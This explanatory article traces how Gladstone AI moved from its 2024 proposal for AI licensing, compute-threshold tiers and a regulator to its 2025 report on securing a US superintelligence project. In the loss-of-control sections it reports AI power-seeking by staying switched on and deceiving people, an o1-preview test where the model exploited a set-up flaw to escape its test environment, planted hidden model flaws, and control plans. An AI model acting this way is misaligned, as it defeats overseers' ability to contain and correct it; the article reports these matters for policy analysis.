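# Gladstone AI's Move from AI Licensing and Compute Limits to "America's Superintelligence Project"

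## The 2024 plan: licences, compute limits and a new regulator

Gladstone AI is a small firm that briefs and trains US government officials on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run it as chief executive and chief technology officer. In February 2024 they asked the US government to license advanced AI development, cap the computing power companies may use for it, and create a regulator to enforce both. Fourteen months later they published a report on how the United States could secure its own effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all tasks.

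### Origins

The Harrises had a startup when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3 persuaded them that making models larger would keep making them more capable. They left their company, spent a year on safety research and government briefings, and founded Gladstone in 2022 with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

Officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the March 2024 article that first reported the plan. In late 2021 the brothers found an office willing to take up the issue, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau sought bids for a report that could help it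 decide whether to add AI to the risks it handles. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people, including US, British and Canadian government officials, cloud providers, security specialists, and formal and informal contacts inside the AI companies. The State Department paid for the document but did not endorse it. According to a notice on the first page, the three authors are responsible for the contents, and their views are not those of the department or the government.

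### The case for intervention

The plan is mostly about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All of them had said they intended or expected to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade. Harris and colleagues defined AGI as a system that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. The first company to build one can expect most of the profit, so each lab has an immediate reason to build bigger systems fast and no comparable reason to spend on safety or security that earns nothing.

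This claim is more about incentives than bad faith. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview from when the plan was released, Jeremie Harris said many lab executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach, and that this gave government an opportunity.

Gladstone saw two dangers in the race, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the use of AI to design or carry out attacks, for instance by finding unknown software flaws or designing pathogens. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. The argument for taking loss of control seriously is that a very capable system pursues whatever goal its training gave it, which may differ from the goal its developers had in mind. On this argument, a system could seek power without malice, because the effective strategies for most goals include gaining power, for example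 by staying switched on, controlling its surroundings or deceiving people who might interfere.

Both dangers grow as models spread. A trained model is a set of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run it. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reported that one lab employee had privately told Gladstone their lab's approach to safety was lax, while another doubted that their lab could contain an AGI, although the lab thought one might arrive soon. Gladstone judged that unless the government helped the labs directly, sophisticated attackers would probably succeed in stealing models, "if they have not already". Theft was a modest part of the 2024 plan but became central to the 2025 report.

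Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the plan at length, already believed most of what the interviews described, but thought they would not convince any informed sceptic. A few frightening quotations from two hundred conversations may come from the two or three most worried people. He wanted to know what share of the people asked thought their lab was unprepared.

### Five lines of effort

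Gladstone arranged its measures in five "lines of effort". The early measures are meant to allow time for the later ones.

In the first part of the plan, the executive branch would act within one to three years. It would set up an AI Observatory to track the field, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on the AI supply chain, including exports of advanced chips. Gladstone also suggested tying export licences to technology built into the chips that would show whether a buyer was using the chips for a large training run.

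The second part of the plan covers preparedness, with working groups across agencies, training for officials, a list of warning signs for AI incidents, and contingency plans. The third part is funding for technical safety research and writing standards. In that third part, Gladstone warned regulators against relying on evaluations, the tests that labs run for dangerous capabilities. A test can't prove that a model lacks a capability, only that it has one, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass.

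The fourth line is central to the plan and requires Congress to act. A new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and issue licences for developing and deploying advanced AI. Companies would need its permission to train models above a certain size, and training above a higher limit would be illegal. Gladstone also urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for violators. Edouard Harris told TIME that this was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and that the firm had looked hard for ways around it. The firm made the recommendation because a user with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails, and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

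Civil and criminal liability would back the licences. *Recent Developments from the Federal Government Relating to AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists some of the suggested offences. Misleading the agency or failing to report high-performance AI hardware accurately might be a misdemeanour, while breaching a licence or ignoring an emergency order to halt development might be a felony.

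The plan's last line of effort would extend the system abroad. An International AI Agency would monitor compliance with safeguards written into international law. It would depend on verification, meaning technical ways to check that another country is keeping an AI agreement without having to trust it. The United States and its allies would also jointly control the AI supply chain. Mowshowitz agreed with the goal, provided the thresholds were right, but asked where China fitted in. He argued that China would have little reason to sign if the allies limited everyone else's access to chips, and he found no account of what would happen if China stayed out.

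### The tiers

Under the plan, who needs a licence depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Compute is a practical measure for a regulator because it depends on hardware. Gladstone regarded high-end chips as the main bottleneck on AI capabilities, and counting chips is easier than judging what a finished model might do.

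The plan illustrates the idea with four tiers. Tier 1 covers models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP and has the lightest controls. Tier 2 begins at 10^23 FLOP, and developers there must test their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A model that scores 70% moves up to Tier 3 regardless of its training compute. Tier 3 otherwise begins at 10^24 FLOP. Developers in this tier need a licence and must guard their models' weights, because Gladstone thought a leak at this level would be irreversible and could threaten national security. Tier 4 begins at 10^25 FLOP. Gladstone considered the risk of loss of control there too high for anyone to train such models yet, but the agency could raise the threshold as evidence of safety built up, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous.

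These numbers were startling in March 2024 because GPT-4 was already a year old and millions of people used it daily. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but the usual outside estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the Tier 4 line. On that estimate, the tiers were much stricter than TIME's description of the example limit, which placed it just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. An estimate half as large would put GPT-4 almost exactly on the Tier 4 line.

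### The breakout timeline

The tiers are based on the breakout timeline, a concept that Harris and colleagues adapted to AI. It is the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch to match the current best. Contingency planners first decide how much warning the government needs, and the regulator then sets compute limits so that nobody outside the system can catch up sooner. In the plan's example, the target is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

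A short calculation, which is not part of the plan, illustrates the scale of the 18-month target. Performing 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 18 months (about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds) takes about 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. A large training run might achieve 40% of that, so it would need roughly 1,100 chips. Anyone with more chips could beat the target, and Meta alone expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. To enforce the target, a regulator would have to know about every cluster of moderate size, which is why the plan devotes so much attention to chip exports, hardware reporting and cloud providers.

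### Reactions

Few experts expected the government to adopt any of this. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that a ban on training above a threshold was "extremely unlikely" without some outside shock. US policy at the time used thresholds only to trigger reporting. On open weights, Allen asked whether developers would simply move to Europe.

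Other critics focused on the people behind the plan. Beall had left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, which launched the day the plan came out, and VentureBeat reported the timing with some suspicion. Jeremie Harris replied that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone, that Gladstone had no say in the launch date, and that the firm had taken no outside funding. These questions don't affect whether the thresholds make sense. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, addressed the plan more directly in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saying he saw both plenty of hype and real threats in it.

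Mowshowitz, who gave the fullest assessment, accepted the structure of light rules at the bottom, licences in the middle and a ban at the top as about the only way a sane system could work. He objected to the thresholds. Banning models at 10^25 FLOP would mean either withdrawing GPT-4 or giving its owner a permanent monopoly, and he saw no politically feasible way to do either. He would have started licensing no lower than 10^25, and in practice at 10^26, where the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order already began. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban, and 10^28 more likely.

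Edouard Harris replied that Mowshowitz had mistaken the numbers for recommendations. He said they illustrated how a regulator could derive consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and that any concrete figure would soon be out of date because the field was moving so fast. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but added that people would treat printed numbers as a proposal anyway. He had a point, because an example that would outlaw the best-known AI model in the world was bound to get attention.

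### Do compute thresholds last?

Harris's answer settles what Gladstone meant, but it does not resolve whether a law based on compute can work if any figure quickly becomes outdated. Readers who commented on Mowshowitz's review raised this problem. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more dangerous models each year. One commenter argued that regulators almost never tighten a threshold once it exists, so they should start with one that looks absurdly strict, which favours Gladstone's low numbers. Another pointed out that a legal limit on compute would itself push researchers to find ways to use less of it.

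Gladstone recognised in the plan that controlling advanced AI through compute could become impractical if the trend went far enough. It raised the possibility of blocking publication of research that improves algorithmic efficiency, but acknowledged that this might hurt US industry and prove unworkable.

Later estimates make the problem look worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, and concluded that monitoring must either cover more and more compute over time or start out broad. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

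Over the two and three-quarter years from February 2024 to late 2026, the threefold annual rate would cut the compute needed for the plan's own example, a model like GPT-4, about twentyfold, to the bottom edge of the licensed tier. The sixfold rate would cut it about 140-fold, to 1.5 × 10^23, barely inside Tier 2. The plan's MMLU test would still catch such a model in Tier 2, but one more year at the same pace would move it into Tier 1, where developers need not run the test. The 1,100 chips in the breakout calculation would fall to about 55 at the slower rate and to eight at the faster one. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and no inspectorate is going to find every such server. These figures are extrapolated from average trends and assume that an outsider knows the labs' latest methods.

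A regulator could guard the current frontier instead of GPT-4, as the definition of the breakout timeline implies. Outsiders rarely get figures for where that frontier lies, but in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, gave one on X. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under Mowshowitz's more practical numbers, none of the models below 10^26 would have needed a licence. Under Gladstone's example, any that used more than 10^25 would have been illegal. Gladstone's limits looked extreme in 2024 but would still have applied to the frontier in 2026, though they would have banned GPT-4 first.

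In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov cautioned in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even at 10^26 FLOP, an 18-month training run would occupy about 5,300 H100s, a cluster that inspectors could plausibly find. The legal research group LawAI, commenting on a draft policy report in California, accepted that compute thresholds can go out of date and argued for revising them, as governments do with numerical limits in other fields. Gladstone's agency would have had the power to revise its thresholds, but it would have had to lower them to cover developers who were already below them.

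## The 2025 report: securing an American superintelligence project

The algorithmic advances that make compute thresholds less effective are also worth stealing. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) reported that researchers at frontier labs think a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. The brothers wanted to know what it would take to keep China from getting such secrets and the models built with them.

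People were already calling for a national project, backed by the government, to build superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted one in a widely read June 2024 essay, and that November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Harrises set out to learn how such a project could work and how it could fail.

### Evidence and scope

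They researched the report for twelve months and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a large technology company's data centre with former special forces operators, who looked at it as an attacker would.

The public version came out on April 22, 2025 with heavy redactions, whose lengths the brothers randomised. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they told TIME that the full text had circulated inside the Trump White House. Most of the interviewees are anonymous. Readers outside government therefore have to take much of the report on trust, especially its claims about attacks, because any detail that would let readers check them would also help an attacker.

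The Harrises left open whether the government should launch a project. They wrote that the problems they found "must be solved – whether or not we launch a national project", and that the existing labs need excellent security either way. Perrigo thought the tone hawkish but agreed that they took no side. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with both brothers on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said of launching a project that "it's not clear that it's the right decision". He called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". Some readers had asked why they were urging a project, while the host, Nathan Labenz, took the report as a warning against one.

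Parts of the text lean towards building. The introduction opens with America's "historic opportunity" to build and control superintelligence, and the conclusion warns that the window for starting a project is closing. Most of this urgency comes from construction times. On Joe Rogan's podcast (transcribed in Speak's *#2311*), the brothers cited people in the labs who thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027 or 2028. A data centre can take well over a year to build, so training runs in those years would happen in buildings that companies were designing in 2025. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that if the designs were insecure, the country could end up with dozens of "essentially stranded assets".

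### No lead to lose

The report's central claim is that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose". Chinese intelligence agencies spy on American companies, which US agencies are not allowed to do. An advance at a private American lab may therefore strengthen China's military before it strengthens America's. National security professionals told the Harrises that, on present terms, the race might end with a US lab coming close to superintelligence, China copying its work and quietly sabotaging it, and Chinese companies finishing the development. Some former officers of the National Security Agency (NSA) thought this was the most likely outcome. If they are right, speeding up a lab's work without improving its security mostly gives China more to steal.

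How far this holds depends on how much China already has. The Harrises wrote that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that the government should assume Beijing knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. The public version supports this with the judgement of a former defence official with counterintelligence experience, many insiders' accounts of lax security, and known cases such as a former Google engineer who took trade secrets for Chinese firms. This evidence suggests that theft is easy and probable. It does not establish that China has everything, though a planner might sensibly assume so.

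One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws. The first gave users access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy them out undetected. He said that management knew about both flaws but left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated". Greg Allen, who had doubted that the government would adopt the 2024 training ban, agreed with the Harrises about security, saying that Chinese attackers badly outmatched the defences of US AI firms.

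The brothers also told Perrigo about an attack on a US company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, and about another that would have shut a site for months if it had succeeded. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, classes the matter as a hazard because no harm had occurred. If the theft happened as the brothers heard it, that label is too mild, because the theft was itself a harm.

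### Buildings, parts and power

The report's best-known figure comes from the data centre visit. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the site. The site's own security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The Harrises summed this up as a $2 billion facility out of service for over six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. They knew of no widely used security assessment that had considered the threat. The estimates came from experienced people after a visit, but nobody tested them. The remedy would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is little compared with the value of the facility.

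Repairs take so long because parts are scarce, and many come from China. Buyers wait years for some components, and only Chinese firms make a few of them. The Harrises expected that if a race got serious, China would slow deliveries to American sites, probably without announcing it, so that buyers would blame ordinary shortages. They also feared tampering. Most electrical substations contain Chinese-made components, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and memory even when the server is off. These chips have privileged access to the rest of the machine, so a compromised supply could put many AI servers at risk at once. The brothers did not claim that China had compromised ASPEED, but they thought it an obvious target and wanted an American-made alternative.

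AI processors have a similar weak point. The Harrises calculated that the Arizona plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could produce about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else (20,000 wafers a month, 80% of them usable, 60 chips to a wafer). That is several times what a five-gigawatt data centre could power. But the chips must then be packaged, or joined to memory and to one another, and TSMC did almost all of that in Taiwan. A packaging plant due to open in Arizona in 2028 would equal only about a tenth of TSMC's planned capacity. The brothers therefore put domestic packaging ahead of new chip plants. They conceded that none of this would matter much if superintelligence arrived within two years, since the country probably had enough chips already.

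For the buildings, the Harrises started from a five-level security scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They thought superintelligence would need level 5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. A security expert who works with the labs told them that even level 4 would take eighteen months to two years, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Some of the defences against electronic eavesdropping depend on how far the servers stand from the walls, which is hard to change in a finished hall. Several teams were studying whether owners could upgrade existing sites to level 5, and had tentatively concluded that they could not.

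RAND's scale deals with theft, but the Harrises argued that a project has to plan for theft and sabotage together. If an attacker wrecks a secure site, they reasoned, the owner must either stop work while a rival pulls ahead or move to a less secure site where theft is easier. A country that is not racing avoids this dilemma because it can keep its weights in safe storage and wait until work can resume, a point they credited to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher.

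New data centres also need electricity. Energy specialists told the brothers that a large gas plant took five to seven years to set up, but could be running in just over two years if there were no permitting or supply delays. The Harrises proposed choosing a site, exempting it from environmental rules, limiting lawsuits, installing three to five gigawatts of gas turbines, and dealing with carbon emissions later.

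### Researchers under pressure

A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of frontier lab researchers are foreign-born and that a fairly high share are Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said Beijing presses people with ties to China for information. They said it starts by using a relative's medical care or career as leverage and goes as far as confiscating property or imprisoning family members.

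The most contested part of the report concerns ethnicity. The brothers wrote that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese, including some US citizens, as national policy. They acknowledged that public sources emphasise nationality more than ethnicity, but relied on several former defence and intelligence officers who said that ethnicity came first. A former national security executive also told them a second-hand story about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked during a power cut because they could not make their required check-ins and feared, for instance, that a parent's insulin might not arrive. Neither the story nor the interviews show how many AI researchers have come under such pressure or given in to it.

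The Harrises called Chinese researchers invaluable to American technology. On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris said Chinese people were the main victims of this coercion, and named the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as the extreme the argument could lead to.

The brothers recommended vetting each person. Recruits would answer detailed questions about family and travel and accept continuous monitoring, which could mean handing over phones and laptops. The brothers thought the government's clearance process was too slow and made too little use of available data, so private firms would run the checks, and an executive order would protect labs that dismissed people because of the results. They also proposed expanding a programme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners. All this would slow research, and the project would lose some of its best candidates. Moving the work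 from San Francisco to remote sites that are harder to spy on would have the same effects, although the brothers suspected that many researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would come anyway.

### Keeping control of the AI

Even a project that kept its secrets could lose control of the AI it built. The Harrises wrote that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% to 80%, and rarely lower. The figures come from talks with twelve current or former frontier lab researchers. Those with a financial stake in the labs gave much the same answers as those without, which counts against the suspicion that insiders exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation. Twelve people are a small sample, and the wide range mostly reflects disagreement, but even a 10%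 chance would be an extraordinary risk.

The brothers' main example was a test of o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The testers asked it to retrieve a piece of text from a program, but a mistake in their set-up stopped the program from starting. Without prompting, the model looked around the network, found a second mistake, and used it to get out of its test environment and retrieve the text in a way the testers had not foreseen.

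The Harrises found the labs' plans for control much vaguer than their plans for capability. Labs expected to build AI agents that could automate AI research, then use them to make better agents. Even the most developed control plans relied on breakthroughs in reading a model's internal workings and removing dangerous tendencies, and on the hope that the same methods would work on stronger successors. The brothers were nonetheless "optimistic that control can be solved well enough" for a national project. They cited the talent working on the problem and the need to keep fear of failure from holding the country back in a race. Neither reason is technical evidence, and elsewhere they accepted that a true superintelligence with its own goals would probably escape containment in the long run. Their more cautious advice was to build the narrowest tools that would give the United States a lasting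 advantage, and to put off general superintelligence until there was confidence that it could be controlled.

Several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control, would have to approve any training run likely to produce weapons-grade capabilities before it began. At least one full-time specialist in AI control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over development. Testers would use the project's own models to try to convince staff of something false, and once the models became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to query them alone.

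Espionage also makes control harder. A former operative of Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, warned that a foreign state with access to the training data could plant a hidden flaw in the finished model. The United States might then build a weapon that the foreign state partly controlled.

### Who would command it

The project would also be dangerous if it succeeded, because a handful of people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Secrecy would keep that group small, and automated research could shrink it further, perhaps to one person. The Harrises thought the constitutional separation of powers was not designed for such concentrated control. They wanted checks in place before anyone needed them, including the power to halt development after a security breach or a failure of oversight.

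The brothers took nuclear command as the closest model. Specialists told them that some commanders have delegated authority to begin a launch decision without the President, subject to further checks, so that they can respond quickly. A superintelligence project could likewise let a few people make narrow, urgent decisions and send larger ones to someone more accountable to voters. The brothers acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because the operator of a nuclear weapon essentially decides where to aim and whether to fire, whereas the user of an AI system can type any instruction. The project would therefore need a way to check instructions. They did not specify what it would be or how many people should approve a major decision.

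The Harrises gave firmer advice on how overseers should get information. Dozens of people in government and the labs had complained to them that lab policy teams filter what officials hear, so they wanted overseers to talk directly and constantly with the technical researchers. They also wanted a duty to report problems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Delay, secure, advance

Under the strategy, the United States would first slow China's progress towards superintelligence, then secure its own research against theft, and only after that continue towards a superintelligence it could control.

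Edouard Harris explained on The Cognitive Revolution why slowing a rival comes first. Making an AI system safe takes time, and a country has that time only if it is well ahead of its nearest rival. It can widen the gap by speeding up, which leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems, or by slowing the rival down. The report proposes slowing the rival "by any means necessary", but the text that follows is mostly redacted. Better intelligence on China might also give the United States an option it lacked in 2025, "the choice not to build superintelligence at all", if controlling it looked unlikely. The brothers ruled out a deal that relied on trusting Beijing, but wanted the project to help develop verification built into chips, which might make agreements possible later.

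The Harrises held that no fortress could protect a project by itself, so delay overlaps with defence. Every experienced operator they spoke to wanted an offensive counterintelligence team that would look for threats and act against them from the first day. Edouard Harris gave the example of a cruise missile: no data centre can stop one, but everyone can see where it came from. Good defences force an attacker to use means large enough to trace, which lets the United States threaten to retaliate. Cheap attacks through deniable proxies are dangerous because they leave too little trace for that threat to work.

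The brothers acknowledged that operations against Chinese AI projects could escalate, possibly to nuclear war, though they thought mutual sabotage was more likely. They argued that any American company approaching superintelligence would provoke the same response, with or without a national project. As evidence that China was already racing, they cited a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They valued the plan at $275 billion by adjusting for Chinese prices, twice its value of $137 billion at the exchange rate. This adjustment is more appropriate for construction and salaries than for imported chips.

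Wider export controls would be part of the delay. US rules relied heavily on blacklists, which Chinese firms evaded through new subsidiaries and shell companies. A recent cap on chip exports to some countries did not count orders of fewer than 1,700 processors. The Harrises wanted to replace the blacklists with short lists of approved buyers and to ban broader classes of chips, because they thought Chinese engineers would find a way around any narrow technical limit.

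The brothers thought that if one department were to oversee a project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure facilities and nuclear non-proliferation. The NSA, the CIA and others would support it. Few of the specialists they asked, including those in government, believed that officials could run frontier AI research day to day. Companies would do the technical work in a partnership, while the department supervised at a high level and closely monitored security, control and the chain of command.

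The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and a secure project would cost significantly more each year. Largely because of this cost, the Harrises proposed that private investors keep paying for capabilities and take a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell, while the government paid for security, control and oversight. Congress could in principle fund everything, but they doubted that it would until there had been an unmistakable demonstration of AI's power as a weapon, and by then it would be too late to build the secure data centres.

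## What changed between the reports, and why

Supervising AI development and paying for its security is a very different job for a government than licensing it, but the Harrises never withdrew their 2024 proposals. When they described their earlier work in the 2025 report, they wrote about what insiders had told them of poor security, including a running joke at one company that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. They did not mention the licensing agency, the compute tiers or the International AI Agency.

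### The two documents side by side

| Matter | 2024 plan | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Regulator that grants licences and punishes breaches | Partner that supervises a project and pays for security, control and oversight |
| Training compute | Limits on American developers | Much more compute at secure American sites, and less for China |
| Liability | Civil and criminal penalties for developers | No equivalent |
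| Power to halt development | Emergency powers held by the government | Checks built into the project |
| Lab security | A requirement for licensed developers | The first condition of having any lead |
| Safety research | Direct government funding | Government funding, with compute and staff set aside inside the project |
| Lab insiders | Important sources for the investigation | Legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems |
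| Export controls | Tighter controls to slow the spread of advanced AI | Broader controls aimed at China, with lists of approved buyers |
| Other countries | International law and an agency to monitor compliance | No deal with China without verification |

The documents differ most sharply over training compute. The brothers estimated that a site with three to five gigawatts of power could run about two million H100s, at least ten times the capacity they thought any single site had in January 2025. If each chip achieved 40% of its peak rate, as in the breakout calculation above, the site would perform about 8 × 10^20 operations per second. In about three and a half hours, it would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which training would be illegal in the 2024 example. The agency could have raised that threshold, but the 2024 plan would still have limited the size of American training runs,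 while in the 2025 report the brothers looked for the power to make them far larger.

The Harrises wrote in 2025 that "deregulation is essential", by which they mostly meant relaxing the environmental rules that delay power plants and data centres. But they also wrote in a footnote that the President or Congress would have to impose stricter and more consistent security requirements on the companies that run frontier AI in large data centres. They suggested exempting AI sites from environmental review if the sites met security requirements, and guaranteeing purchases of chips packaged in America. The 2024 plan would have required companies to get permission to train large models, while the 2025 proposals mostly offered them help in return for being secure.

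Many of the researchers who gave the Harris brothers estimates of the risk of losing control of a superintelligence had raised those estimates over the previous year. The brothers still wanted it to be possible to halt the project, including if technical evidence showed that controlling a superintelligence would be too difficult. But in the 2024 report the power to stop belonged to a government outside the labs, while in 2025 the brothers wanted it built into a project whose leaders would also be trying to stay ahead of China.

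China's role changed as much as the government's. Harris and colleagues never named China in the executive summary of the 2024 plan. They described competition among the labs as a key driver of the risk, and warned that countries might start an arms race unless someone managed the competition carefully. A year later the brothers wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on", and they judged security, energy, hiring and even democratic oversight partly by whether each would help the United States stay ahead. Some of the later worries were already in the 2024 summary, where Harris and colleagues listed geopolitics as a possible obstacle to coordination and acknowledged that excessive regulation might harm innovation and competitiveness.

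### The brothers' own account

On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said the report was meant to make progress on a dilemma that two groups each saw only half of. Many people in AI safety doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence, so they conclude that everyone must slow down, and they play down the evidence that China would cheat on an agreement. National security officials have seen China break its word, so they conclude that no deal is possible and that the United States must therefore race to win. Jeremie Harris added that this second argument assumes that loss of control is not a real problem or that somebody will solve it along the way.

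Jeremie called the combined problem overconstrained because the brothers thought both groups were right about the facts. Labenz objected that the two dangers are connected, because a reckless race makes losing control more likely. Jeremie agreed that the remedies conflict. He meant only that believing China is a serious adversary is no reason to doubt that AI could escape control, or vice versa.

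The brothers did not say which group their 2024 plan belonged to. It looks closer to the first because it called for limits on training and an international agency, although one of its authors had worked at the Defense Department and the client dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

The Harrises' view of China is directly relevant to one of the proposals they dropped, the International AI Agency. In 2025 they wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on superintelligence. They cited Russia's violations of a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and China's unwillingness to discuss its nuclear build-up.

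Jeremie told Labenz that any bargain would first need new hardware. AI chips would sit in an enclosure that prevents tampering or at least reveals it, perhaps with another chip inside to check what goes in and out. He loved this line of research but feared that designing, making and debugging the chips would take too long. Edouard said the specialists they knew were not optimistic that any enclosure could withstand sustained attack by a country that possessed it. He would still put a few billion dollars into the work in case it succeeded.

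This hardware did not exist in 2024 either, when the brothers proposed an international agency, so its absence cannot explain why their position changed. They may have learned more about China between the two reports. Jeremie said their research had shown them how much China could already threaten American infrastructure, and that the United States had fewer options than many people in AI safety believed. The 2025 investigation relied heavily on former intelligence officers and special forces operators, who had learned in their careers to expect the worst of rival states.

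The brothers' belief that China had penetrated the labs also weakens the reasoning behind the compute tiers, although they did not make this connection themselves. The breakout timeline assumes that a rival has to train its own model. A limit on compute can keep such a rival from catching up for 18 months, but it does not prevent a rival from stealing a model's weights. The Harrises wrote in 2025 that when an adversary does this, the developer's lead in training that model "instantly goes to zero", or below zero if the thief has made discoveries of its own.

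They also thought there might be little time left. Frontier researchers told them in early 2025 that AI agents able to automate most software engineering were less than a year away. Insiders said AI was already writing as much as half of the code at their labs. In the 2024 plan, the licensing agency and liability rules were measures for the long term, which Harris and colleagues defined as four years or more. Counting from February 2024, that meant 2028 at the earliest, and the people the brothers cited in 2025 thought human-level AI might already exist by then.

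Jeremie came closest to explaining why "America's Superintelligence Project" proposes no regulator when Labenz asked what would happen if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave up the race and warned the world. Jeremie expected a lot of media attention, followed by gridlock in Congress, and thought regulation would probably not come soon enough to matter. The President would then consider what he could do with emergency powers, see China close behind, and face the same choice as before. Edouard said that small interventions can work when two or three companies are racing, but that America had four or five superintelligence projects by his count, and one company's withdrawal would not stop the others. Neither brother said that these were the reasons they had stopped proposing licences.

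They were more explicit about why they had turned to buildings and supply chains. Jeremie spoke of "one-way doors", decisions that are hard to reverse and that people often make without noticing, such as how much space to leave between servers and walls. The brothers wanted to find such decisions early, while better choices were still easy to make. It is easier for a regulator to tighten a licence later than to change the layout of a finished building.

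### A different question

The reports may differ partly because they answered different questions. The State Department had wanted advice on a new kind of risk, while the brothers chose to ask in the 2025 report how a government-backed superintelligence project could work if the country ended up with one. Jeremie said they had deliberately avoided asking which legal powers the government would use.

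A report with that scope has no obvious place for rules about companies outside the project, so the lack of a licensing proposal is weak evidence that the brothers had turned against licensing. The scope explains less about their attitude to China, because they could have asked how to secure a project and still treated an international agreement as a serious alternative to it.

The 2025 report names no client or funder, so it doesn't show whether a client influenced it. Jeremie said in March 2024 that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, but that was before the new work began.

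Mark Beall's departure from the firm does not fully explain why it dropped the licensing proposals either. He was the third author of the 2024 plan and was not an author of the 2025 report. But Edouard Harris was the plan's lead author and defended its thresholds in public.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

The influence of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is easier to establish because the brothers acknowledged it. Edouard told Labenz that they began the report "in the wake of" the essay because somebody needed to work out the details of the scenario it described, whether or not it came true. The report refers to twelve months of work, which would put the start in about April, so one of the two dates must be approximate.

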